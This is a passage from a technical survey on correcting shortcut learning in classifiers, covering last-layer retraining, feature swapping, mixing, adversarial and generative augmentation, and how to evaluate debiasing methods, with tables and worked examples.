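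On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups, because the group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the group of blond men and so receives most of the additional weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights possible from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but this also failed. With weights based on the true groups, the same last layer reached 86%. Any method that sets its weights from predictions and class labels alone, including Just Train Twice, has this limitation on CelebA.

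AFR also loses much of its benefit when labels are noisy, as an earlier section showed. *Enhancing Robustness of Last Layer Two-Stage Fair Model Corrections* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in last-layer methods by first comparing neighbouring examples to correct their labels.

### Newer last-layer methods

According to Jo and colleagues, last-layer retraining has become a dominant design for removing shortcuts. Much of the recent work tries to remove its remaining need for group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVaLS, which refits the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. EVaLS chooses settings without group labels by dividing some validation data into artificial groups that differ in how often the shortcut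 holds, then comparing accuracy on the worst-performing group. *LACER* instead estimates the groups by clustering validation examples on their features and losses, and reports results comparable to refitting with the true group labels.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the features as well as the last layer. Within each class, it separates the examples whose features are closer to another class's average than to their own class's average. If the shortcut is strong, these are the conflicting examples. The method averages the two sets with equal weight to estimate where the centre of the class would be if the shortcut were uninformative. It then rescales each feature to pull all the class's training examples, including the aligned ones, towards that centre, which shrinks the shortcut features. Finally, it retrains the classifier on the new features. Worst-group accuracy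 was about 20 points higher on average than with ordinary training.

The separation works only if the shortcut is strong enough. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the shortcut feature is $B$ times as strong as the core feature and agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of examples. The separation is exact if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. With 95% agreement, the shortcut has to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature, but with 60% agreement it has to be more than twice as strong.

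Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, restrict how far the last layer can change. Their method is now called MARLA, though the first version of the paper called it LEIA. It uses the same 80/20 split as AFR and similar weights, without the correction for class size. It then looks for the few directions in which the features of the weighted examples vary most, and adds a correction to the original scores using only those directions:

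$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of features, the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ chosen directions, and $A$ is the only part that training changes. With two classes and 2,048 features, a new last layer has 4,096 weights, while a correction along ten directions has 20. A few conflicting examples are more likely to be enough to learn 20 weights than 4,096.

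The next table gives worst-group accuracy. The methods in the first three rows use no group labels, and their settings are chosen by accuracy on the worst class. The methods in the last two rows use group labels only for choosing settings.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| DFR without group labels | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
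| MARLA without group labels | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MARLA | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

MARLA's main strength is that it hardly needs group labels. Without them, it loses at most about 2 points on these datasets. Restricting the correction matters most when there are no group labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.1% to 82.0% and varied much more between runs. AFR also changes the whole layer and does as well as MARLA on Waterbirds, but it uses group labels to choose its settings.

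AFR can do much worse than ordinary training when researchers choose its settings without group labels. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 52.7%. MARLA scored 94.2%, but its difference from ordinary training was within the variation between runs. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%.

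The comparison may understate how well some of MARLA's competitors perform. GSR, which sets weights with influence functions, scored 70.9% on Waterbirds and 39.6% on CelebA in these experiments, even though it still had group-labelled validation examples. Qiao and colleagues had reported 92.9% and 87.0% for GSR. EVaLS also did poorly on CelebA, at 58.3%. These differences probably come from how the researchers chose the settings, so an independent comparison is needed to confirm MARLA's lead.

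MARLA depends on the first network's probabilities for the given labels, so, like AFR, it can go wrong when those labels are wrong. It also assumes that the errors lie along a few directions. In a synthetic test with several small groups, each requiring a different direction, worst-group accuracy recovered fully only when the correction had at least as many directions as there were small groups.

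### What each approach takes from aligned examples

The published results for softened labels and last-layer retraining are hard to compare. Both methods have been tested on MNLI, but softened labels were tested against the word-overlap shortcut and last-layer retraining against the negation-word shortcut. The methods also use aligned examples differently, so they suit different datasets.

With softened labels, aligned examples help to train every layer of the main model, but the model learns less from them as the shortcut becomes more reliable. For example, suppose a scribbled seven in Colored MNIST has the usual colour for sevens, and the biased model and the teacher each give the correct label a probability of 99%. The softened target is then 10.6% for "seven" and 9.9% for each of the other nine digits, so the main model learns almost nothing from the image, even if none of the sevens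 in other colours are scribbled. Softened labels are better suited to data like MNLI, where the biased model predicts most labels with only moderate confidence.

With last-layer retraining, the same image has its full weight while the network learns features. Its gradient shrinks once the network has learned the colour, so it may still contribute little to learning shape, but Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments suggest that the network learns shape anyway. On a five-class version of coloured digits, a new linear classifier on the network's features was nearly as accurate as a network trained without the shortcut, even where the original network had scored 0% on its worst group. The experiments didn't test rare handwriting styles separately, so it is unclear how much of the variety in the aligned images the features capture.

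Confidence regularisation needs no held-out data with group labels, but it does need a biased model that fails on conflicting examples, and it requires training two full networks in addition to that model. DFR needs a balanced held-out set, but it can start from an existing network and takes only minutes on a single graphics processor, even for more than a million images.

This makes last-layer retraining useful for diagnosing the problem as well as fixing it. If a last layer retrained on balanced data does well on held-out conflicting examples, the network has already learned the core features, and the other layers probably don't need retraining. If it does badly despite a reasonably large balanced set, the features are probably inadequate, and the feature extractor needs different training data or a different objective.

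## Building conflicting examples out of aligned ones

Last-layer retraining relies on the network having learned the core features from aligned examples despite the shortcut. A more direct approach is to change the aligned examples so that they contradict the shortcut. Suppose all the scribbled sevens in Colored MNIST have the usual colour for sevens. Combining their shapes with another digit's colour creates conflicting examples. Reweighting could not supply these because the training set contains no scribbled sevens in other colours.

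If the shortcut is known and easy to alter, ordinary image processing is enough; a few lines of code can recolour a digit, for example. Other shortcuts are unidentified or, like gender in a photograph of a face, hard to separate from the rest of the image. For these, researchers have tried swapping features inside the network, mixing whole images, perturbing pixels and editing pictures with generative models.

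### Swapping features inside the network

Lee and colleagues developed feature swapping in their 2021 paper on diversity. Their network has two encoders, one intended for core features and one for the shortcut. Each encoder turns an image into its own list of numbers, or vector, and has its own linear classifier. Both classifiers receive the two vectors joined together. Training has four parts:

1. The shortcut encoder and its classifier train with GCE, which keeps them focused on whatever is easy to learn.
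2. The core encoder and its classifier train with cross-entropy, multiplied by the difficulty score from Learning from Failure. Each loss updates only its own encoder.
3. After 10,000 training steps, the method also shuffles the shortcut vectors within each batch. This joins almost every core vector to the shortcut vector of a different image.
4. The core classifier learns to predict the class of the image that supplied the core vector. The shortcut classifier learns to predict the class of the image that supplied the shortcut vector.

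If image $a$ supplies the core vector and image $b$ the shortcut vector, the core classifier's loss on the pair is

$$W(a)\;\mathrm{CE}\big(C_{\text{core}}[z_{\text{core}}(a),\, z_{\text{short}}(b)],\; y_a\big)$$

where $W(a)$ is the difficulty score of image $a$. If $a$ is a red zero and $b$ is an orange one, the joined vector describes an orange zero with the label "zero".

In a batch of 256 Colored MNIST images at a conflict ratio of 1%, two or three images break the colour rule. After shuffling, about 230 of the 256 pairs break it, because a random partner has the matching colour only one time in ten. The difficulty scores still give more weight to each original conflicting image, but in the earlier worked example the aligned images held 89% of the total weight. This was a weakness in Learning from Failure because training on those images reinforced the shortcut. In the swapped part of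 the loss, the same 89% applies to vectors that mostly break the colour rule.

The delay matters because both vectors mix shape and colour early in training, so swapping them at that stage produces mislabelled noise. On Colored MNIST at 1%, the two-encoder network scored 74.0% without swapping, 72.3% with swapping from the start and 81.7% with delayed swapping.

### How much swapping gains

The table shows accuracy on test data without the correlation, except for BFFHQ, the dataset of faces labelled by age, where gender is the shortcut. The BFFHQ test set contains only conflicting images, and random guessing would score 50% on it.

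| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.19% | 52.50% | 65.22% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.09% | 61.89% | 81.73% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.86% | 71.03% | 84.79% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.17% | 80.57% | 89.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.08% | 28.57% | 29.95% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.82% | 33.07% | 36.49% |
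| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.06% | 39.91% | 41.78% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.42% | 50.27% | 51.13% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.87% | 62.20% | 63.87% |

On Colored MNIST, swapping beats reweighting by 9 to 20 points. At a conflict ratio of 5%, reweighting even falls slightly below ordinary training. On the photographs, swapping adds only 1 to 3 points to what reweighting already achieves. The gains are about as small on the two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 that Nam and colleagues used. (The paper's ablation table lists 52.31% for the full method on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%. That is probably an error, because it would exceed the method's own result with five times as many conflicting images.)

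Swapping's large gain over Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST depends on a low score for Learning from Failure. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reran both methods on the dataset. With 1% conflicting examples, Learning from Failure scored 78.6% and swapping 80.2%, which is well within the variation between runs. With 5%, they scored 89.4% and 89.9%, both far above the 82.1% of ordinary training. The largest gap between the two methods at any ratio was 3.5 points. A better estimate of what swapping adds may be the 8 points in Lee and colleagues' own ablation, which compares the same network with and without it.

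Swapping also needs enough data to learn the two encoders. Arora and Mazumder (2023), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, trained on 3,000 Colored MNIST images instead of 60,000. Swapping scored 42.3% when 1% of the images (about 30) were conflicting, and 67.4% when 5% were. Learning from Failure scored slightly higher both times, at 43.7% and 68.8%.

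The method works only if the core vector excludes the shortcut. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing each test image's shortcut vector with another image's. The core classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.4% on Colored MNIST and hardly changed on the other two datasets. The classifier therefore makes little use of the shortcut vector, but the core vector could still contain the shortcut. On BFFHQ, the shortcut classifier identified gender correctly 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The shortcut vectors swapped there may have contained little information about gender, which would explain the small gain.

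### Mixing pairs of examples

A simpler way to combine two images is to average their pixels. Mixup, a common training technique, does this with random pairs:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b$$

With random pairs, most mixtures combine two aligned images and keep the shortcut. The debiasing versions choose pairs in which shortcut and class disagree.

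If the shortcut is labelled, it is easy to choose which examples to mix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed LISA, which mixes two kinds of pair. The first kind has the same class but different shortcut values, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The mixture blends both backgrounds, and because mixtures of landbirds have the same range of blends, the background no longer indicates the class. The second kind has the same shortcut value but different classes, such as a waterbird and a landbird that are both on land. The label of this mixture depends on the mixing ratio, which the background doesn't indicate. For text, LISA mixes a pretrained model's internal representations instead of the words.

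| Dataset | Ordinary training | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (two classes) | 0.0% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% |

In these results, LISA's worst-group accuracy is 1 to 7 points higher than that of fixed weights. However, the first two columns for Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to the results Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019, so they probably come from that paper rather than from new runs with equal tuning.

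Mixing brings aligned images into the conflicting groups, but the small number of conflicting images still limits it. If each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water (aligned) in the Waterbirds training set were mixed with one of the 56 waterbirds on land (conflicting), each conflicting image would appear in about 19 mixtures on average.

SelecMix does the same without shortcut labels. It trains an auxiliary network to place images of the same class close together, with a loss that emphasises pairs that are already similar, so the clusters follow the shortcut. For each image in a batch, it then picks either the least similar image of the same class or the most similar image of another class. The picked image is likely to be conflicting. SelecMix mixes the two images, giving the picked one at least half the weight (75% on average), and gives the mixture the picked image's label.

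At a conflict ratio of 0.5%, SelecMix reached 70.5% on Colored MNIST, compared with 67.4% for swapping and 63.9% for Learning from Failure. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it reached 38.1%, compared with 30.0% for swapping and 29.4% for Learning from Failure, so its advantage was larger on photographs. SelecMix recovers less of the aligned images' variety than these results might suggest. Hwang and colleagues describe the aligned image as noise added to a conflicting one, and an aligned image from another class contributes no core features of the labelled class.

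In each batch, Arora and Mazumder's method treats the 5% or 10% of images with the highest difficulty scores as conflicting and mixes them with the rest, but only within the same class. In the experiment with 3,000 Colored MNIST images, it scored 48.9% at a conflict ratio of 1% and 74.6% at 5%, about 5 or 6 points above Learning from Failure. On a tenth of Corrupted CIFAR-10, at a conflict ratio of 5%, it scored 41.2%, against 32.2% for Learning from Failure and 33.2% for swapping. Part of the gain on photographs may come from pretraining, because Arora and Mazumder first trained their own network to recognise rotated images and don't mention doing so for the other methods.

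The same experiments included a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which half of the images were conflicting, leaving almost no shortcut to remove. Learning from Failure scored 71.8% on it, below the 74.6% of ordinary training. Swapping and hybrid mixing both scored about 75%, so they are safer choices when it is unclear whether a strong shortcut exists.

### Altering pixels to fool the biased model

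Lim, Kim and colleagues, in *BiasAdv*, generate conflicting examples with an adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image's pixels to change a model's prediction. The method looks for a slightly altered image $\tilde x$ that maximises

$$\mathrm{CE}_b(\tilde x, y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_d(\tilde x, y)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_b$ and $\mathrm{CE}_d$ are the losses of the biased and the debiased model. Raising $\mathrm{CE}_b$ makes the biased model wrong, and keeping $\mathrm{CE}_d$ low preserves the features that the debiased model uses. For one photograph of an old man, the biased model's prediction changed from 99% "old" to 99% "young", while the debiased model's fell only from 99% to 97% "old".

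The debiased model then trains on both versions. If the original has weight $W$, the altered copy has weight $\beta(1-W)$. On BFFHQ, where $\beta = 0.5$, an aligned face with a weight of 0.07 gets a copy with a weight of 0.47, almost seven times as large. The aligned images thus regain some of the influence they lose through reweighting.

Adding BiasAdv to Learning from Failure raised accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 36.8% at a conflict ratio of 0.5%, and from 50.7% to 57.8% at 5%. On the conflicting faces in BFFHQ, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 72.4%. On MetaShift at a conflict ratio of 1%, worst-group accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

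A person can barely see the changes, and the man in the example still looks like a man. But the attack does seem to remove a cue that the network uses, even if a person wouldn't call that cue gender, which suggests that the altered images serve as conflicting examples and not just as a form of regularisation. Lim and colleagues compared several kinds of noise on BFFHQ. Random noise raised accuracy on conflicting faces only to 64.3%, and attacking the debiased model instead of the biased one lowered it to 60.8%. Attacking the biased model without protecting the debiased one's prediction gave 66.1%. In a plot of the network's features, the altered images also lay among the real conflicting ones.

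### Editing pictures with a generative model

Image editors that follow written instructions can change the shortcut visibly and leave most of the picture alone. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, use existing models for the whole process, so they don't have to train a generator:

1. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, such as "woman", "tie" or "forest".
2. For each class, the method keeps the keywords that make the class more likely than usual. From these it selects the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class.
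3. An image editor makes two new versions of each image. One changes the shortcut and keeps the class, turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes the class and keeps the shortcut, turning her into an old woman.
4. A classifier trains in the ordinary way on the originals and the edited images together.

In the cow and camel data, "grass" gives 0.71 bits of information about the class. "Snow" behind a single cow gives 0.0005 bits, so the method would ignore it even though it appears only with a cow. But a visible hump on every camel would give a full bit and rank above the background, since the method excludes only the class name from the candidates. The method found plausible shortcuts on all four test datasets, such as "water" for waterbirds and "woman" for young faces, but someone who knows the classes should read the list before editing anything.

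The main experiment used training sets with no conflicting examples, so reweighting could not have removed the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on conflicting test images, with accuracy on aligned ones in brackets.

| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.6% (100.0%) | 38.0% (99.3%) | 20.0% (97.3%) | 21.7% (95.1%) |
| Learning from Failure | 1.1% (100.0%) | 39.5% (97.9%) | 30.4% (83.5%) | 39.9% (83.5%) |
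| Feature swapping | 0.8% (100.0%) | 35.1% (98.0%) | 23.8% (91.2%) | 38.0% (90.5%) |
| SelecMix | 2.2% (99.9%) | 39.2% (92.2%) | 32.4% (72.3%) | 54.7% (84.2%) |
| BiasAdv | 2.9% (100.0%) | 40.7% (99.1%) | 15.4% (95.1%) | 23.6% (94.0%) |
| BiasEdit | 91.3% (96.6%) | 62.5% (98.9%) | 59.0% (96.9%) | 58.3% (91.5%) |

Swapping, mixing and adversarial images mostly fail when the training data has no conflicting examples, because all three need some to tell the shortcut from the core features. In BiasAdv, for instance, the debiased model also learns the shortcut, so an attack that preserves this model's prediction also preserves the cue it should remove. BiasEdit instead uses models trained on other data to distinguish the shortcut from the core features.

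BiasEdit only partly succeeds on photographs. On the last three datasets, where guessing would score 50%, its classifiers score at most 63% on conflicting images but more than 90% on aligned ones, so they still rely heavily on the shortcut. These were small networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained network might do better.

The extra images help even when the dataset doesn't grow. When Seo and colleagues cut the combined dataset back to its original size, average accuracy over conflicting and aligned images fell by at most 5 points and stayed far above that of ordinary training. Editing images also worked better than generating new ones from written descriptions. On BFFHQ, the generated images lowered average accuracy from 68.6% to 62.0%, while the edited ones raised it to 80.7%. A written description leaves out pose, camera angle and many other details that an edit preserves.

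Editing the shortcut, such as the background behind a gull, preserves the original gull and so recovers diversity that reweighting leaves unused. Editing the class, such as turning the gull into a landbird, makes the variety of birds depend on what the editor can produce. Edits to the shortcut alone worked better on three datasets, but edits to the class worked better on Waterbirds, with an average of 72.0% against 66.9%.

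BiasEdit's gain was smaller on less tidy data. On web photographs of doctors and nurses, where gender was the shortcut, it raised accuracy on conflicting images from 44.0% to 53.1% but lowered accuracy on aligned images from 92.4% to 88.3%.

*SAGE* (2026) adapts an image generator to clusters found in the training data, then uses it to add rare kinds of image and to create a balanced synthetic set for last-layer retraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) works with text. It finds word pairs closely tied to one label and has a language model minimally rewrite the first sentence so that a different label becomes correct and the same word pair occurs with two labels.

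### When generated examples are redundant or wrong

A generative model has also learned correlations, so editing one feature can change another. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that an existing method put dark patches on some women's chins when it made their faces older, because older men in the data often had beards. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits to hair colour that also changed gender. On CelebA, such an edit would turn a dark-haired man into a blond woman, producing another aligned example. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that written instructions alone can't prevent this, because they don't specify which features should change together.

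Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, make a more general objection. They studied class imbalance, where the usual remedy creates artificial members of the rare class. They call a synthetic example valid to the extent that a real case with the same features would belong to that class. If $f_1$ is the distribution of real minority examples and $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a case with features $x$ belongs to the minority, even a perfect generator has an average error of

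$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim f_1}\big[1-\eta(x)\big]$$

Suppose one patient in fifty develops a complication, and a certain set of test results is ten times as common among those patients as among the others. A patient with these results has only a 17% chance of the complication. A synthetic patient with the same results and the label "complication" may look exactly like a real case, but the label would be wrong for 83% of real patients with those results. More data or a better generator can't remove this error, because the classes overlap. Where they don't overlap, the error disappears, but an ordinary classifier already succeeds and the synthetic data add nothing. Across 91 methods for creating such data, the median gain in F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) over simple baselines, such as class weights or a different decision threshold, was below 0.01.

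Little of this dilemma carries over to shortcuts. A waterbird on land is rare, but its shape still determines its class, so a correct synthetic picture of one has a correct label. The picture is also not redundant, because models trained the ordinary way misclassify many waterbirds on land even though shape is enough to separate the classes. Hassanat and colleagues limit their claims to two-class problems with tabular data and make an exception for generators that bring in outside information, as an image editor does. The error floor returns when the core features leave the class uncertain, as in predicting deaths from clinical notes.

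A second theory covers shortcuts directly. Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*, analysed what happens when synthetic examples fill every small group up to the size of the largest. The excess risk then has two parts:

$$O(\text{generator's bias}) + O\big(1/\sqrt{n_{\text{maj}}}\big)$$

The generator's bias measures how far training on its examples departs from training on real ones. The second part is sampling noise, which depends on the size of the majority groups, $n_{\text{maj}}$, not on the few conflicting examples. Synthetic data therefore replace the noise of a small group with the generator's errors, which collecting more aligned examples reduces only if it improves the generator. On Waterbirds, 98% of the waterbirds on land would be synthetic after balancing, so almost everything the model learned about that group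 would depend on the generator's quality.

### Checking generated examples

The simplest check is to look at a random sample of the generated images and see whether the class is still right, the shortcut has changed, and everything else has stayed the same. If 100 randomly chosen images contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Seo and colleagues had 22 people rate 80 edited photographs for correctness, preservation of other features and naturalness, and the average scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Visual inspection doesn't work for adversarial images or swapped vectors.

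Real conflicting examples that the generator has never seen provide a stronger test. Hassanat and colleagues find the withheld real example most similar to each synthetic one and check whether it belongs to the intended class. Withholding the real examples is essential because, when they compared synthetic examples with the data used to create them, the nearest match was usually an example that the synthetic one was made from. The test then underestimated the true error in at least 96% of cases.

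For a shortcut, the comparison set should contain equal numbers of each class with the same shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on land. Otherwise most of the near matches will come from the more common class. Some real conflicting examples should also be run through the test to show what score perfect examples would get. In Hassanat and colleagues' experiments, the estimated error was 28 to 53 percentage points too high with only 35 withheld minority examples, but nearly right with a few hundred. Half of the 56 waterbirds on land would therefore be too few. The 133 in the validation set would be a better reference, provided that other images remain for the final evaluation.

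For feature swapping, a linear classifier can test whether the core vector still contains the shortcut. The classifier predicts the shortcut from that vector alone, on data where shortcut and class are unrelated. Accuracy well above chance means the swapped examples still carry their old shortcut.

Editing can leave traces in an image, which is a risk if all the originals are aligned and all the edited images are conflicting. A network could learn to predict the class that usually goes with the background when there are no traces, and to reverse that rule when there are. It would then fit all the training data but fail on real conflicting images, which have no such traces. This could partly explain BiasEdit's large gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, though imperfect edits would have a similar effect. One precaution is to pass some aligned images through the same editor without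 changing their shortcut, for example by replacing one lake with another.

The last check is whether the generated examples improve on simpler uses of the same data. The comparison should include well-tuned reweighting, because weak baselines explain much of swapping's apparent advantage on Colored MNIST. It should also vary the amount of synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) points out that generated images can contain artefacts, so accuracy doesn't necessarily rise as more are added.

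## Choosing a method and judging the result

The first step is to train a model the ordinary way, tune it properly and measure its accuracy on each group. If accuracy on the worst group is close to accuracy on the others, there is little to fix, and several of the remedies would make the model worse. If it is much lower, the choice of method depends on four facts.

A useful first step is to count the distinct conflicting examples in each class, treating near-copies as one. Plain reweighting suits classes with thousands of them. If there are only a few dozen, last-layer retraining, synthesising examples or collecting more data is a better fit, because reweighting cannot add variety that the examples lack. No study has established the number at which to switch, and it probably depends on how varied the class is.

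The next step is to find out whether the groups are labelled and whether the class labels are reliable. If the groups are labelled, the natural starting point is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's frequency. Otherwise, the best use of the budget is usually to add group labels to a few hundred validation examples. Unreliable class labels are a reason to avoid methods that emphasise high-loss examples.

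The third fact is whether the backbone (the feature extractor) can be retrained. If it can't, the choice is mostly between last-layer methods. Even if it can, retraining just the last layer takes little compute and helps show whether the backbone needs improving.

Last, decide how much in-distribution accuracy the project can afford to lose. Suppose a remedy costs $a$ percentage points on aligned examples and gains $c$ points on conflicting ones. It reduces the total number of errors if the share of conflicting cases in actual use is above

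$$\frac{a}{a+c}$$

If errors on conflicting cases are more costly than others, the remedy is worthwhile at a lower share.

| Method | Conditions that favour it | Main reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reweighting | Many varied conflicting examples, known groups, early stopping | The network has to train until it fits every example |
| Subsampling | The smallest group is large, or the network will fit all its training data | The balanced set would be tiny |
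| Last-layer retraining | Few conflicting examples, a good pretrained or frozen backbone | The features don't capture the class |
| Softened labels | In-distribution accuracy must not fall, and the shortcut is only moderately reliable | The shortcut predicts nearly every label |
| Synthesis | Almost no conflicting examples, and a shortcut that is easy to edit | Nobody can check the generated examples |

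### A case with 3,000 conflicting examples

Suppose a wildlife survey has 60,000 training pictures from automatic cameras, half of deer and half of wild boar. The cameras took 95% of the deer pictures by day and 95% of the boar pictures by night, so darkness is a shortcut for "boar". That leaves 1,500 pictures of deer at night and 1,500 of boar by day. The camera's clock provides the group labels, so nobody has to add them by hand.

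Inverse-frequency weighting gives each conflicting picture a weight of 10 and each aligned one a weight of 0.53, which results in an effective sample size of 11,400. Subsampling would keep 6,000 pictures. Either method should leave enough data to fine-tune a pretrained network, so the survey can try both and doesn't need a biased model or an image generator.

Automatic cameras often take pictures in bursts. If each visit by an animal produces ten pictures, the 1,500 pictures of deer at night come from only 150 visits. All the pictures from one visit should go into the same split of the data. Otherwise, a model can score well on the test by memorising visits it saw in training.

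Suppose the test results are as follows.

| Model | Aligned pictures | Conflicting pictures | In-distribution average | Average with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 70% | 95.7% | 83.5% |
| Reweighting | 93% | 88% | 92.8% | 90.5% |

Reweighting lowers accuracy by 4 points on aligned pictures and raises it by 18 on conflicting ones, so the two models are equally accurate overall when 4/22, or 18%, of the pictures conflict. In the original forest, where 5% of pictures conflict, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. In a forest where hunting has made the deer more nocturnal and 40% of pictures conflict, the ordinary model would score 86% and the reweighted one 91%. The reweighted model is the better choice if the surveyors plan to move the cameras.

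### A case with thirty conflicting examples

Suppose a factory has 6,000 photographs of tiles, half cracked and half sound. Of the cracked tiles, 2,985 were on a black conveyor belt and 15 on a grey one. Of the sound tiles, 2,985 were on the grey belt and 15 on the black one.

With equal group weights, each conflicting photograph counts as much as 199 aligned ones, and the effective sample size is 119. Subsampling would leave 60 photographs. A large network could easily memorise the 30 conflicting photographs, so neither method is promising for training the whole network.

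The best remedy is to put 200 cracked tiles on the grey belt and 200 sound ones on the black belt and photograph them. If that is impossible, software can easily cut out each tile and paste it onto a picture of the other belt, which makes a conflicting photograph from each of the 5,970 aligned ones. It should also paste some tiles onto a new picture of their own belt, so that traces of editing don't reveal the class.

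The thirty real exceptions are then more useful for testing than for training, though they give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model gets 12 of the 15 cracked tiles on grey right, its accuracy on such tiles could plausibly be from 55% to 93%. That is enough to detect a complete failure, but not to choose between two fairly good models.

If the factory can't edit the pictures or retrain the backbone, it could use half of the thirty photographs to refit the last layer. This might work, since automatic feature reweighting worked on Waterbirds with about 11 held-out waterbirds on land. But it would leave only seven or eight photographs per group for the test.

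### What to measure

A useful report gives the accuracy on every group and the number of test examples behind it, along with the worst-group accuracy, the average with all groups weighted equally, and the in-distribution average. With only one of these numbers, a reader can't tell whether a remedy improved the model or just moved its errors from one group to another.

Accuracy on a rare class can also hide false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures show a rare species. One model finds 10 of them and raises 10 false alarms. A reweighted model finds 18 but raises 49 false alarms. Accuracy on the rare species rises from 50% to 90%, but precision, the share of detections that are correct, falls from 50% to 27%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found a similar conflict between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision.

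*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a stricter standard: a remedy passes only if no group does worse than under well-tuned ordinary training. The reweighted model in the camera example would fail because it loses 4 points on aligned pictures. This standard is demanding for shortcut removal, since some of the ordinary model's accuracy on those pictures comes from the shortcut. It makes more sense when the groups are people, each group with a claim not to be harmed.

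A new method should be compared with ordinary training, inverse-frequency weights and subsampling, using the same number of settings tried, the same validation data, the same rule for choosing a model and several random seeds for each. When Tan and colleagues tuned ordinary training thoroughly on seven image datasets, many debiasing methods did not reliably beat it. A composite form of data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, consistently improved fairness without lowering accuracy. For ordinary training, the choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights mattered more than network depth or batch size, so those are the settings to tune first.

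### Why labelled validation data flatters a method

Many methods described as needing no group labels do train without them, but use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This gives the methods a substantial advantage. On Waterbirds, they can use 599 labelled conflicting images, more than twice the number in the training set. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure both did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds when their settings were chosen without those labels, as described earlier.

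The method in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns its features without group labels, then uses group-labelled validation data to track candidate networks, refit the last layer, tune the regularisation and select the final model. The paper states this openly and rightly compares the method with others that have access to the same kind of data. It also usefully points out that if the last layer will be refitted, candidates should be ranked after refitting, because a network with a poor last layer may still have the best features.

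Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, found that several well-known papers did not say how they chose their settings. They propose choosing by the harmonic mean of accuracy on aligned and conflicting validation examples:

$$\text{AC score} = \frac{2\,A_{\text{aligned}}\,A_{\text{conflicting}}}{A_{\text{aligned}}+A_{\text{conflicting}}}$$

Suppose one model scores 98% on aligned examples and 50% on conflicting ones, and another scores 93% and 85%. If 5% of the validation examples conflict, the first model has the higher ordinary validation accuracy, 95.6% to 92.6%, but the second has the higher AC score, 89% to 66%. Calculating the AC score requires knowing which validation examples conflict, so it still uses shortcut labels.

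If there are no such labels, Yang and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy on the worst class works surprisingly well. A fair evaluation of a label-free method should use a rule like this for every method, including ordinary training. If labels are available, every method should be allowed to use them, and last-layer retraining on the labelled data should be one of the baselines.

### Whether the benchmarks resemble real biases

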